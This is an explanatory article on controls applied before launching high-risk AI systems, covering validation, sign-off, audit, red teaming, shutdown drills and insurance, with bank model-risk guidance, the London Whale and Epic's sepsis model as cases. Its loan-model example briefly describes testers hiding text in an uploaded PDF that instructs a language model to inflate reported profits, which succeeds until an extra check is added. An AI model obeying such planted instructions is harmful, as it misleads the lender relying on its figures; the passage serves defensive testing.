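# Controls required before a high-risk AI system is put into use: validation, sign-off, audit, adversarial testing, shutdown and insurance

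## What the six controls are and when they apply

Organisations use AI to make or shape decisions about loans, medical diagnoses, job applications and public benefits. A pre-deployment control is a check that such a system must pass, or that someone must formally waive, before the organisation puts it into use. Six controls are common: independent validation, executive approval, external audit, adversarial testing, a tested way to shut the system down, and a review of insurance and liability. Some come from law, some from a regulator's guidance, and some only from a company's own policy.

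The practice is older than today's AI. US bank regulators issued guidance on faulty models in 2011, when most of those models were statistical formulas for estimating credit and trading losses. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it in April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

Controls take time and money, so most rules require them only for high-risk systems, meaning those whose failure or misuse could seriously affect people's safety, rights, money or access to services. The duties may fall on both the developer, which builds the system (EU law calls it the provider), and the deployer, which puts it to use. A bank that builds and uses its own loan model is both.

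### How a system comes to count as high-risk

The EU's AI Act identifies high-risk systems mainly through a list. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only particular uses within each area count. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive and use the developer's intended purpose to decide whether a system falls under it. Adding a human to the decision does not take a system off the list. The European Commission explains that a separate route covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment.

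A developer can claim an exemption for a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, still requires the developer to document the claim before launch and register the system. These Annex III rules do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

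A list gives developers a firm answer in advance about whether a system is high-risk, but it draws some odd distinctions. Under the Commission's draft, a system that scores a person's creditworthiness for a mortgage is high-risk, but one that only sets the price of the loan or is intended solely for travel loans is not.

US federal agencies classify AI mainly by the effect of its output. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) is a memorandum that binds agencies but not private firms. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, civil rights, health, safety, or access to housing, credit and employment. The memorandum also lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, but an official can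 argue in writing that a listed use falls short of the definition, and an unlisted use can still meet it. The classification therefore depends heavily on how "principal basis" is read, since an agency can describe almost any score as one input among several.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, now uses "super intelligence" to mean what it used to call AI. Its framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), ties the rating to the consequences of failure and the power the bank gives the system. Technical sophistication matters little. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. The federal memorandum would not count that simple agent as AI, because its definition excludes systems that follow only human-written rules.

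The OCC's rating also takes human oversight into account, whereas a system can qualify under the EU list and the federal definition with or without it. Lowering a rating because of oversight makes sense where the person has the time and authority to disagree, but oversight is a weak reason to do so where a clerk confirms hundreds of outputs a day.

The three tests can treat the same small-business lending model differently. Under the Commission's draft, a model that assesses only incorporated companies is not high-risk, even if the bank also checks the credit of an owner who backs the loan. A model that examines a sole trader's personal finances is high-risk because a sole trader is a natural person, but the draft does not count a model that uses only business data as evaluating a natural person. The federal memorandum covers credit for "an individual or entity", so it would include a company's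 loan, but only if a federal agency made the decision. The OCC would ask what a wrong decision does and who can reverse it, but it refers ordinary scoring models, which neither generate content nor act as agents, to the April 2026 guidance.

The legal label is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a system's errors can do, because a wrongly refused loan can close an incorporated bakery as easily as one owned by a sole trader.

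### The six controls

| Control | Question | Who performs it | Record | Failure it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent validation | Does the system work for its intended use? | People who did not build it and do not gain from its launch | Report of tests, limits and unresolved findings | Errors and unsuitable uses that the builders missed |
| Executive approval | Will a named person accept the remaining risk? | A senior manager with authority to refuse | Signed decision, with conditions and waivers | A launch that nobody owns, or a known problem that nobody weighed |
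| External audit | Does the system, or the process around it, meet stated criteria? | A party outside the organisation | Report on which others can rely | Unfounded assurances from inside |
| Adversarial testing | How could someone make it fail or cause harm? | Testers who act as attackers or reckless users | Log of attacks, results and fixes | Misuse and rare failures that ordinary tests miss |
| Shutdown mechanism | Can staff stop it in time, and what takes over? | Engineers, operations staff and a person with authority to stop it | Written procedure and results of drills | A fault that spreads because nobody can, or may, halt it |
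| Insurance and liability review | Who pays if it causes harm? | Lawyers, insurance managers and insurers | Analysis of contracts, cover and exclusions | Losses that the organisation cannot pay |

Validation and adversarial testing (also called red teaming) both involve running the system and looking for faults, but they use different cases. Validators mostly want cases that resemble real use, because they need to know how often the system is wrong. Adversarial testers try to construct the worst case they can. A loan model may do well in validation on ten thousand ordinary applications and still approve a crude forgery.

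Regulators also use "validation" to mean different things. *Enterprise-Wide Model Risk Management for Deposit-Taking Institutions* (2017), from Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, used the term only for continuous checking and used "vetting" for the check at a fixed point, such as first approval. Most rules use "validation" for both.

Executive approval makes a named person responsible for the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the other controls. It produces no new evidence about the system. The approving executive or another senior official may also grant a waiver, a recorded decision to allow use even though a required control has not been met. The EU's conformity assessment, in which a developer shows that a product meets legal requirements before sale or use, draws on several of the six controls and is not a separate one.

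### Who builds, who reviews and who audits

Developers choose the data, train the model and run the first tests. They know the system best, but they tend to miss flaws that come from their own assumptions. A developer who assumed that future borrowers will resemble past ones, for example, is unlikely to design a test that would show this is false. Developers also usually have something to gain from a launch. Independent reviewers therefore repeat the developers' tests and add their own.

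Internal auditors work for the same organisation as the reviewers but are further removed from the model. They check that the reviewers did the work, that findings led to fixes and that the person who signed had the authority to do so. They do not normally test the model again. If they also validated models, they would be inspecting their own work. Outside auditors serve customers, regulators and others who have no reason to take the organisation's word, although the organisation often chooses and pays the auditor.

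A reviewer needs more than independence from the builders to be useful. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, reviewers should provide "effective challenge", which requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and standing and influence within the organisation. A junior analyst in another department can be independent but lack the influence to delay a launch. Other rules are less demanding. The federal memorandum requires a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development. In 2017, OSFI expected banks approved to use their own internal models to have an independent function, but let banks on the standard approach house it within a general risk management unit.

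A similar division applies to companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department, examines a requirement that these companies assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It connects the requirement to good practice in other safety-critical industries.

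### A loan model from proposal to launch

Suppose a mid-sized US bank wants a model to decide small-business loan applications of up to $100,000. The bank and all the figures here are invented. The model estimates the chance that a borrower will default within two years. It approves applicants below 3%, refuses those above 10% and passes the rest to a loan officer. A vendor's language model reads the tax returns and bank statements that applicants upload.

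**Proposal and rating.** The head of small-business lending becomes the model's owner and writes down what it may decide, what it may not decide (such as loans to start-ups with no accounts) and when a person must step in. The risk department gives the model a high rating because it refuses applicants without human review, and a firm short of cash may fail before an appeal is decided. The project stops here if nobody will own the model or if its purpose is too vague to test.

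**Validation.** After the developers finish their own tests, reviewers from a separate unit reproduce the results from the raw data. They run the model on loans from a later year than the training data and compare its errors by region, industry and size of firm. The model badly underestimates defaults among restaurants, because the training data come from years when government relief kept many of them open. It cannot launch until the developers correct it or the owner removes restaurants from its permitted use.

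**Adversarial testing.** Testers now try to cheat the system. One edits a bank statement to double a firm's revenue, and another hides text in a PDF that instructs the language model to report higher profits. Under the pass mark the bank set beforehand, no forgery that a fraudster could make in an hour may lead to an automatic approval. The hidden text works, so engineers add a second check on the extracted figures and the reviewers validate the altered system again. The possibility of such changes is one reason to do adversarial testing before sign-off.

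**Shutdown drill.** Operations staff rehearse switching the model off. New applications go to loan officers within minutes, as planned, but the payment system continues to pay out loans the model approved that morning because it keeps its own copy of the decisions. The drill has failed, so the launch is delayed. The launch would also be delayed if the only person authorized to order a shutdown could not be reached at night.

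**External audit.** An outside firm might check the model against fair-lending rules. The bank can skip this audit unless a law, contract or bank policy requires it. An adverse report blocks the launch only if one of these also requires a clean report before launch.

**Insurance and liability review.** Lawyers and the bank's insurance manager ask who would pay if the model wrongly refused a thousand firms. The vendor's contract may cap its liability at a year's fees, and the bank's policies may exclude some claims over AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard policies left significant gaps. The bank should not launch the model if it could face an uninsured loss that it could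 not bear, but for a smaller loss it may only lower the loan limit.

**Executive approval.** The chief credit officer reads the whole file, including any objections the reviewers still hold, and can refuse, approve, or approve with limits, such as a human check on the first 500 decisions. This step comes last because it depends on the others, and an executive who signs earlier accepts risks that nobody has measured.

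Real projects don't always follow this order. *Guideline E-23*, the new rules for 2027 from the Canadian regulator OSFI, covers design, review, deployment, monitoring and decommissioning, but says these stages need not happen in sequence. For example, lawyers can read the vendor's contract in the first week.

Some of the work must be repeated after a material change. The Executive Office of the President defines a "significant modification" as a change to the system, or to the conditions of its use, that makes earlier evaluations misleading. By that definition, the bank may have to repeat work even if the code stays the same. If it raises the loan limit to $500,000, the reviewers must test the model on larger loans, the lawyers must consider larger losses and the executive must sign again. If the vendor replaces the language model, the bank must repeat the forgery tests and validate the extracted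 figures again. If the bank lets the system pay out loans itself, the risk rating changes and the bank must repeat every control, including a new shutdown drill that covers payments.

Models that keep learning in use are harder to handle because they have no obvious moment of change. OSFI tells institutions to set their own criteria for when such a model has materially changed. This is practical, but it lets a bank set the threshold so high that the model never crosses it.

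### Two questions to ask of every control

Whether a control can stop a launch depends on who can refuse, whether someone else can overrule them, and what happens to an organisation that goes ahead anyway. An audit report that arrives after launch cannot stop it, whatever power the policy gives it. It also matters whether the rules are worded as requirements. The OCC framework mostly describes what a bank "may" do, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no enforceable requirements. Any power to block a launch under it has to come from the bank's own policies or from other rules. Federal agencies, by contrast, must discontinue high-impact AI that does not comply, unless an official grants a waiver.

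*Is there evidence that the control reduces harm?* Signatures and completed reports show only that people carried out the control. A record of faults they found and fixed before launch, like the restaurant error in the invented bank, is better evidence. A comparison of harm with and without the control would be better still, but it is hard to obtain. Organisations apply the strictest controls to their riskiest systems, so the systems with the most controls may also have the most incidents. Prevented harms also usually leave no trace. Accidents in which a control was missing are easier to study and can show how the damage happened, but not how often the control would have prevented it.

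## Independent validation in US banks

Before the 2011 guidance on faulty bank models, the OCC had issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. Some banks were also subject to capital rules that explicitly required validation. Those rules let a bank use its own models to calculate how much capital it must hold against losses, so a bank whose model underestimated losses would hold too little capital to absorb them.

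The Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly published the 2011 guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number. It covered design, documentation, use and internal audit as well as validation. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another federal bank regulator, adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that withdrew it.

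According to the regulators, a model can do damage because its calculations are wrong or because a bank uses a sound model for a purpose it does not suit. A validation therefore holds only for a stated use, since a model that predicts loan defaults well among city shops may be useless for farms.

"Effective challenge" was already the guiding principle in SR 11-7, which linked it to reviewers' incentives and influence. Reviewers have better incentives when they work apart from the developers and when their pay reflects the quality of their reviews. Their influence comes from explicit authority and the backing of senior managers, and a bank can demonstrate it by pointing to models that it changed because of their findings. The regulators did not think a model's users could provide effective challenge alone, because users are less likely to question a result that favours them.

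Banks were supposed to match the amount of validation before a model's first use to its risk. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed. If they couldn't be fixed, the bank was to reject the model. Risk-control staff were supposed to have the authority to restrict a model's use. All this was guidance, written with "should" throughout.

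### The parts of a validation

Validators usually start with conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design makes sense for the job. For the invented bank's small-business loan model, they would read the developers' documentation and ask why the developers chose these variables, what alternatives they tried and whether the data resemble the bank's future borrowers. They could find the restaurant problem, in which firms that were failing had stayed open because of government relief, at this stage, before anyone runs a test.

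Validators also run sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and watching the output. Suppose rounding lowers a firm's reported revenue by 1%, and its predicted chance of default rises from 2.9% to 10.5%. The firm goes from automatic approval to automatic refusal, so the model is unstable. Validators also vary several inputs together to find unexpected interactions, and try extreme values to find where the model stops working.

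Conceptual review is harder with machine learning, because the developers may have no theory of why the model combines hundreds of variables as it does. In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that for some models it may be more practical to compare the model with others, or to measure how it reaches its results, than to evaluate its theory.

The next part, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened. Its main form is back-testing, which uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Setting aside a random fifth of the original data is useful but cannot replace a back-test, because those loans went through the same economy as the rest. The loan model predicts default within two years, so validators may have to wait that long to learn the outcome of a new loan. Before launch, they have to use older loans. After launch,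 they can watch for early signs such as missed payments in the first three months. They never learn whether the applicants that the bank refused would have repaid.

Ongoing monitoring starts when the model goes into use. Staff check that the data feeds are still accurate and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They also compare the model with a benchmark, such as a second model or figures from a credit bureau. Agreement with the benchmark is only weak evidence that the model is right, since two models built on the same relief-era data would both be wrong about restaurants. Monitoring also covers overrides, the cases in which staff reverse the model's result. If loan officers' overrides keep turning out better than the model's results, the model probably needs rebuilding.

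Models bought from a vendor are harder to validate because the vendor may keep the code, data and method secret. Under SR 11-7, a bank was to ask the vendor for test results, known limitations and evidence of how it developed the model, and then validate its own use of the product. A bank can do much of this validation without seeing the model's code. For example, it can submit the same firm twice with different revenue, compare the vendor's scores with its own default records, and run another model alongside. But it needs information about the training data to tell whether the vendor trained the model on the same loans the bank uses to test it, which would make the results look too good. SR 11-7 also called for a plan in case the vendor withdrew the model or went out of business.

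### A calibration check

A model is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often the events occur. Suppose the loan model gives each of 10,000 past loans a 2% chance of default. It predicts 200 defaults, but 260 occur.

Some difference is normal, since even a perfect model will not hit 200 exactly. If the loans default independently of one another, the standard error of the count, which measures its typical random variation, is:

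√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = √196 = 14

If the model were correct, the number of defaults would fall between 173 and 227 about 95% of the time. The actual count is 60 higher than predicted, or 60 ÷ 14 ≈ 4.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce an excess this large less than once in ten thousand tries. The validator objects because the model understates defaults by more than chance plausibly explains, and because the error is expensive. If each default costs the bank $40,000, the extra 60 cost $2.4 million that the loan prices did not cover.

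The developers have a reasonable reply, which is that loans do not default independently. A recession or a regional flood hits many firms together, and this makes the count vary more. If the correlation between any two loans is only 0.001, the standard error rises from 14 to about 46:

√(196 × (1 + 9,999 × 0.001)) ≈ 46

The excess is then only 1.3 standard errors, which is unremarkable. So the validator has to check where and when the extra defaults occurred. If most came from one flooded county, the developers can plausibly blame bad luck. If they are spread evenly over regions and years, the model is probably too optimistic. Even when bad luck is the explanation, the bank must decide whether it can afford similar losses again.

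Sample size also matters. With 1,000 loans and the same rates, the model predicts 20 defaults and 26 occur. The standard error is 4.4, so the model passes even though defaults are again 30% above the prediction. A small bank, or a validator looking only at restaurants, may miss an error that would be obvious in a large portfolio.

A badly calibrated model can still rank borrowers correctly by risk. In that case the developers may only need to raise every prediction by about 30%. SR 11-7 called for an independent review of that adjustment too.

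### The London Whale

In early 2012 JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office held very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers pay their debts. The trader responsible became known in the market as the London Whale. The positions lost at least $6.2 billion, according to the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

The office measured its risk with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in twenty. The office had just adopted a new model. According to passages of the Senate report in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, the man who developed the model also operated it, at the portfolio manager's request. Some components were flawed and untested, and staff had to upload key trading data by hand every day. The office's calculated risk fell by 50%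 overnight.

When the bank's Model Review Group reviewed the model, it noticed that staff calculated VaR manually on spreadsheets, which it considered "error prone" and "not easily scalable", according to the bank's task-force report, as quoted in ISG Research's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013). A risk committee approved the model anyway, and the bank never built the system to automate the calculations.

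The review missed a mistake in one of the spreadsheet's formulas. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported from the task force's findings that the mistake lowered the VaR figure. Forensic Legibility, an unsigned website that cites the same report, gives the most specific account. It says the spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the mistake halved an estimate of volatility, or how much prices move. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, for example, the change is about 9.5% of the average (105) but only 4.8% of the sum (210). It is unclear how much of the 50% fall came from this formula, because the bank replaced the whole model at once.

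A back-test can expose an error of that size. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses should exceed a one-in-twenty VaR on about 3 of 60 trading days. If the VaR figure is half what it should be, losses will exceed it on about 12 days.

The reviewers did not find the formula, but they had already identified the manual process as a weakness. SR 11-7, which had been in force for most of a year, advised banks to keep seriously deficient models out of use or constrain them tightly. The reviewers were competent enough to see the danger but apparently lacked the influence to make the bank remove it. The task force found a similar weakness inside the investment office, where the risk committee met infrequently and some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices. The OCC later called the way the bank had put the model into use "absolutely unacceptable".

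A sound VaR model might not have prevented the loss. Another of the bank's risk models indicated that losses could total $6.3 billion, almost exactly the amount lost, and a risk manager in the office dismissed the result. But according to Forensic Legibility, the new VaR model concealed breaches of the office's risk limits that the old one would have shown. A correct figure would have given managers elsewhere in the bank a better chance of noticing the positions while they were smaller.

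### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. They also withdrew several related documents, including the OCC's 1997 credit-scoring guidance (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026).

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Supervisory expectations, phrased as "should" | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |
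| Use before validation | Where validation is not feasible, for instance for lack of data; temporary exceptions with deadlines and limits | Also for an urgent business need, with limits on use or closer monitoring |
| Independence | Generally, reviewers with no responsibility for the model and no stake in the result | Enough independence to stay objective; the rigour of the review counts above organisational structure |
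| Serious defects | No use, or use under very tight constraints, until fixed | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted" |
| Frequency | Review of each model at least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Scope | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets; excludes generative and agentic AI |

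Some of these changes are small. SR 11-7 already called for independence to be judged "by actions and outcomes" and let developers do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it. It also let banks use a model before validation in some cases. SR 26-2 adds commercial urgency as a reason for doing so and leaves out the deadline for finishing the validation, so a temporary exception can last as long as the model is in use.

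The assurance about supervisory criticism restates a broader rule. A regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile already barred OCC examiners from criticising a bank for "non-compliance" with any guidance, though they could cite guidance as an example of sound practice. A footnote in SR 26-2 also preserves the regulators' power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" resulting from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds an unvalidated loan model must therefore show that using it was unsafe or illegal, not just that the validation report is missing.

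In 2026 the OCC also changed how it uses that remaining power, issuing a joint rule with the FDIC on unsafe or unsound practices and on "matters requiring attention", the formal criticisms that examiners send to banks. In the announcement, carried in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, described the changes as a return to risk-based supervision. According to The Paypers' *OCC revises bank enforcement and supervision policies*, examiners may now issue these criticisms only for practices that meet defined criteria, and must tailor them to factors related to financial risk. That could make it harder for examiners to criticise a poor validation before it has cost the bank money.

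Validation under SR 26-2 protects applicants mainly where their interests coincide with the bank's. In 2011 the regulators defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences" from wrong or misused models, and in 2026 they narrowed this to "adverse financial consequences". A model that wrongly refuses loans to creditworthy firms may cost the bank only some interest, while the firms may close. Fair-lending law still forbids discrimination, but a model can be inaccurate without being discriminatory.

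### The argument over looser guidance

The OCC (2026) announced SR 26-2 as part of its effort to "reduce unnecessary burden" and to examine banks according to their risks. Skilled validators are expensive, and a bank that reviews every model each year spends some of their time on models that hardly matter, such as a forecast of how many cashiers a branch needs. That time would be better spent on a model that approves loans. The case against annual review of every model is stronger for small banks. Even before the revision, the OCC had told community banks that its guidance did not require annual validation.

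The quality of a review arguably matters more than whether a separate department carries it out. JPMorgan had a separate validation department, which did not prevent its losses. A bank with three modellers cannot staff such a department, and an outside expert who spends a week on the model may find more than an independent in-house reviewer who knows little about lending.

An examiner can check reporting lines and dates in an afternoon, but judging the rigour of a review takes expertise and time, and a bank can call almost any review rigorous. In a related argument, an opinion article in American Banker says that a policy forbidding staff from using unapproved AI tools is only an instruction, and that governance requires auditable evidence that staff follow it. Under SR 26-2, a bank can have a well-written validation policy but face little pressure to prove that it works.

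Competition between banks also gives them a reason to launch early. The people who call a model urgent are usually the ones who want it, and traders or lenders may want it because its results favour them. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) argues that banks still gain from careful work, because those that rank their models by importance and oversee their vendors well can launch new models faster and more safely. CRA is a consulting firm that advises banks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and the benefit would be weakest for a bank that needs results this quarter.

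There is a good case for making validation requirements proportionate, and regulators could have done so by exempting minor models and small banks. The urgency exception is harder to defend for models that decide loans or measure large risks. If a bank cannot wait, it can set a date for the validation and use the model only for small decisions until then, as SR 11-7 suggested.

### Generative and agentic AI

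SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which can take actions. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. In the invented bank's system, SR 26-2 therefore covers the statistical model that predicts default but not the vendor's language model that reads tax returns and bank statements. The default model depends on the language model's output. If the language model reads $80,000 of revenue as $800,000, the default model could approve a firm it should have rejected, even if it was properly validated.

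The agencies promised in April to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) found signs that more guidance was coming. But on 9 July, CRA still described the request as planned.

On 4 November the OCC issued its "super intelligence" framework, mainly for systems SR 26-2 leaves out. The framework has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The OCC suggests systems with more serious consequences may warrant "more independent validation", tighter limits on what they can do alone and more direct human oversight.

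The framework also includes illustrative risk tiers and a method for assigning systems to them. According to Morrison Foerster, the factors a bank might use include the consequences of a failure, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its permissions. The invented bank's language model would look fairly safe on permissions, since it only reads documents, but riskier on consequences, because the bank automatically approves some applications based on the model's reading.

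SR 11-7's methods need some changes for a language model. A conventional scoring model gives the same answer to the same input every time, but a language model may not, so validators have to submit the same bank statement repeatedly. The vendor may also update the model every few weeks, so a validation report can be out of date before the next review. The framework allows for both problems by letting a bank adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how variable the system is and how fast it changes. Read literally, this could allow a bank to make its checks less independent as well as more.

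Rare errors are also hard to detect. If validators test the language model on 300 bank statements, a model that misreads 1% of statements, or about 100 in every 10,000, would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The bank must therefore run a large test before launch or keep checking a sample by hand afterwards. The OCC's monitoring components cover such low-frequency events, and its resilience components cover tests of whether a bank can suspend a system and recover.

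The framework is not binding, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) points out. It also does not apply to examiners at the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. It will affect banks through the questions that OCC examiners ask and the work banks do to prepare their answers. Harker's *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) argued, before the framework was released, that examiners already had tools to make sure that banks use AI safely. The power over unsafe or unsound practices extends to generative AI, but examiners would have to show that a particular use was unsafe, and there is little settled practice to compare it with because the technology is new.

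### Evidence that validation improves models

Neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 cites a study comparing validated models with unvalidated ones. The regulators relied on supervisory experience and industry feedback. Supervisory experience is some evidence, since examiners see inside many banks, but outsiders cannot check it, and banks rarely publish their validation reports. The London Whale case is better documented, but it is only one example of a failed review.

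SR 11-7 proposed looking at how often validation led a bank to change a model or restrict its use. A validation team that has reviewed 200 models without prompting any changes is probably not challenging the developers. Frequent changes are harder to interpret, because the developers may be careless or the validators may be requesting trivial changes to look busy.

A bank would learn more by continuing to run the version that the validators rejected, without letting it make decisions, and comparing it with the corrected version once the outcomes are known. SR 11-7 recommended this kind of parallel test when a bank adjusts an existing model. Suppose the original loan model predicted that 2% of restaurants would default, the corrected one predicted 4%, and 3.8% did. The bank would then have direct evidence that validation improved the model, and could estimate how much money that saved.

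Banks that use SR 26-2's urgency exception to launch a model before validating it could also provide evidence, by recording what the late validation finds and what the errors cost in the meantime. The comparison with models validated before launch would be imperfect, since models launched in a hurry may be worse to begin with, but regulators could collect results from many banks and publish them without naming the banks.

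## Validation where the system is used: AI in hospitals

Hospitals often buy a finished AI model from the company that supplies their electronic health records, which has tested it on patients elsewhere. Even if the testing was careful, the results can mislead a hospital about how the model will perform on its own patients.

The best-documented example is a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors struggle to recognise sepsis as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of hospital records software, released the model to warn them, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

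### The test at Michigan

Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model gave each patient a risk score every 15 minutes, and the software sent an alert when the score passed a threshold. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

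*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the sepsis model's scores against the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

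The researchers also compared the model with the hospital's doctors. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one in every 38 patients it flagged. An alert was most likely to help these patients.

Most of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from their different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary in use between hospitals, and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

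Epic's sample was about ten times the size of Michigan's, but a larger sample could not have fixed this problem because every added case would have had the same kind of label. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's suspicion of sepsis could raise the score. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study that counted only predictions made before treatment began. In that study, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Much of the model's apparent performance seems to have come from what doctors already suspected.

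Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model and found an average AUC of 0.65. Results across one network of nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Two other Epic models, for readmission and end-of-life care, also did worse than Epic had reported. But a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate scored 0.79, close to Epic's 0.80, so developers' tests are not always too optimistic.

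Some evidence favours the sepsis model. One before-and-after study found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after alerts based on the model began. Dutta and colleagues think this result could be seriously biased. The study identified cases from billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis will record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive.

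### Why seven alerts in eight were false

At Michigan the model had a sensitivity of 33%, meaning that it flagged a third of the patients with sepsis. Its specificity was 83%, meaning that it correctly stayed silent for 83% of the patients without sepsis. Applied to 10,000 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis, these rates give:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 231 | 1,581 | 1,812 |
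| No alert | 469 | 7,719 | 8,188 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

Only 231 of the 1,812 alerts are right, which is 12.7% (Michigan's exact counts give 12.1%). Even with a specificity of 83%, false alarms outnumber all the sepsis cases two to one because so many patients don't have sepsis. Nurses and doctors who find nothing wrong after seven out of eight alerts may start to ignore the correct ones too.

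The same model would do better or worse with other patients. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, one alert in 26 would be right where 2% of patients have sepsis, and one in three in an intensive care unit where 20% have it. In practice, sensitivity and specificity also change, because very sick patients without sepsis can look much like those with it.

Changes in coding can alter a model's measured performance even if every alert stays the same. Suppose the hospital's coders start to record sepsis in 300 milder cases, and the model had flagged 17% of these, the same share as among patients with no recorded sepsis. The records now show 1,000 cases, of which the model caught 282. Its sensitivity has dropped from 33% to 28%, while the share of correct alerts has risen from one in eight to one in six. A manager could conclude that the model has become worse or better, although neither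 the model nor the patients have changed.

A hospital's workflow affects a model's performance because the model can use only what staff measure and record. If a hospital takes blood samples later than the developer's test sites did, the model has less data in the first hours. Alerts can also affect the outcome they predict. Some definitions of sepsis require a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can contribute to the patient being counted as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. Conversely, if early treatment prevents organ damage, a useful alert may be counted as a false alarm. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists new laboratory equipment as another cause of changes in performance and notes that models built before COVID-19 behaved unpredictably during the pandemic.

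### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, replacing the original formula with a more flexible model built from many decision trees. Epic trained this model to predict sepsis as defined by the Sepsis-3 clinical criteria instead of by billing codes. Hospitals could also retrain it on data from their own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it locally. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The first version, run silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version outperformed it at every site. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the study's.

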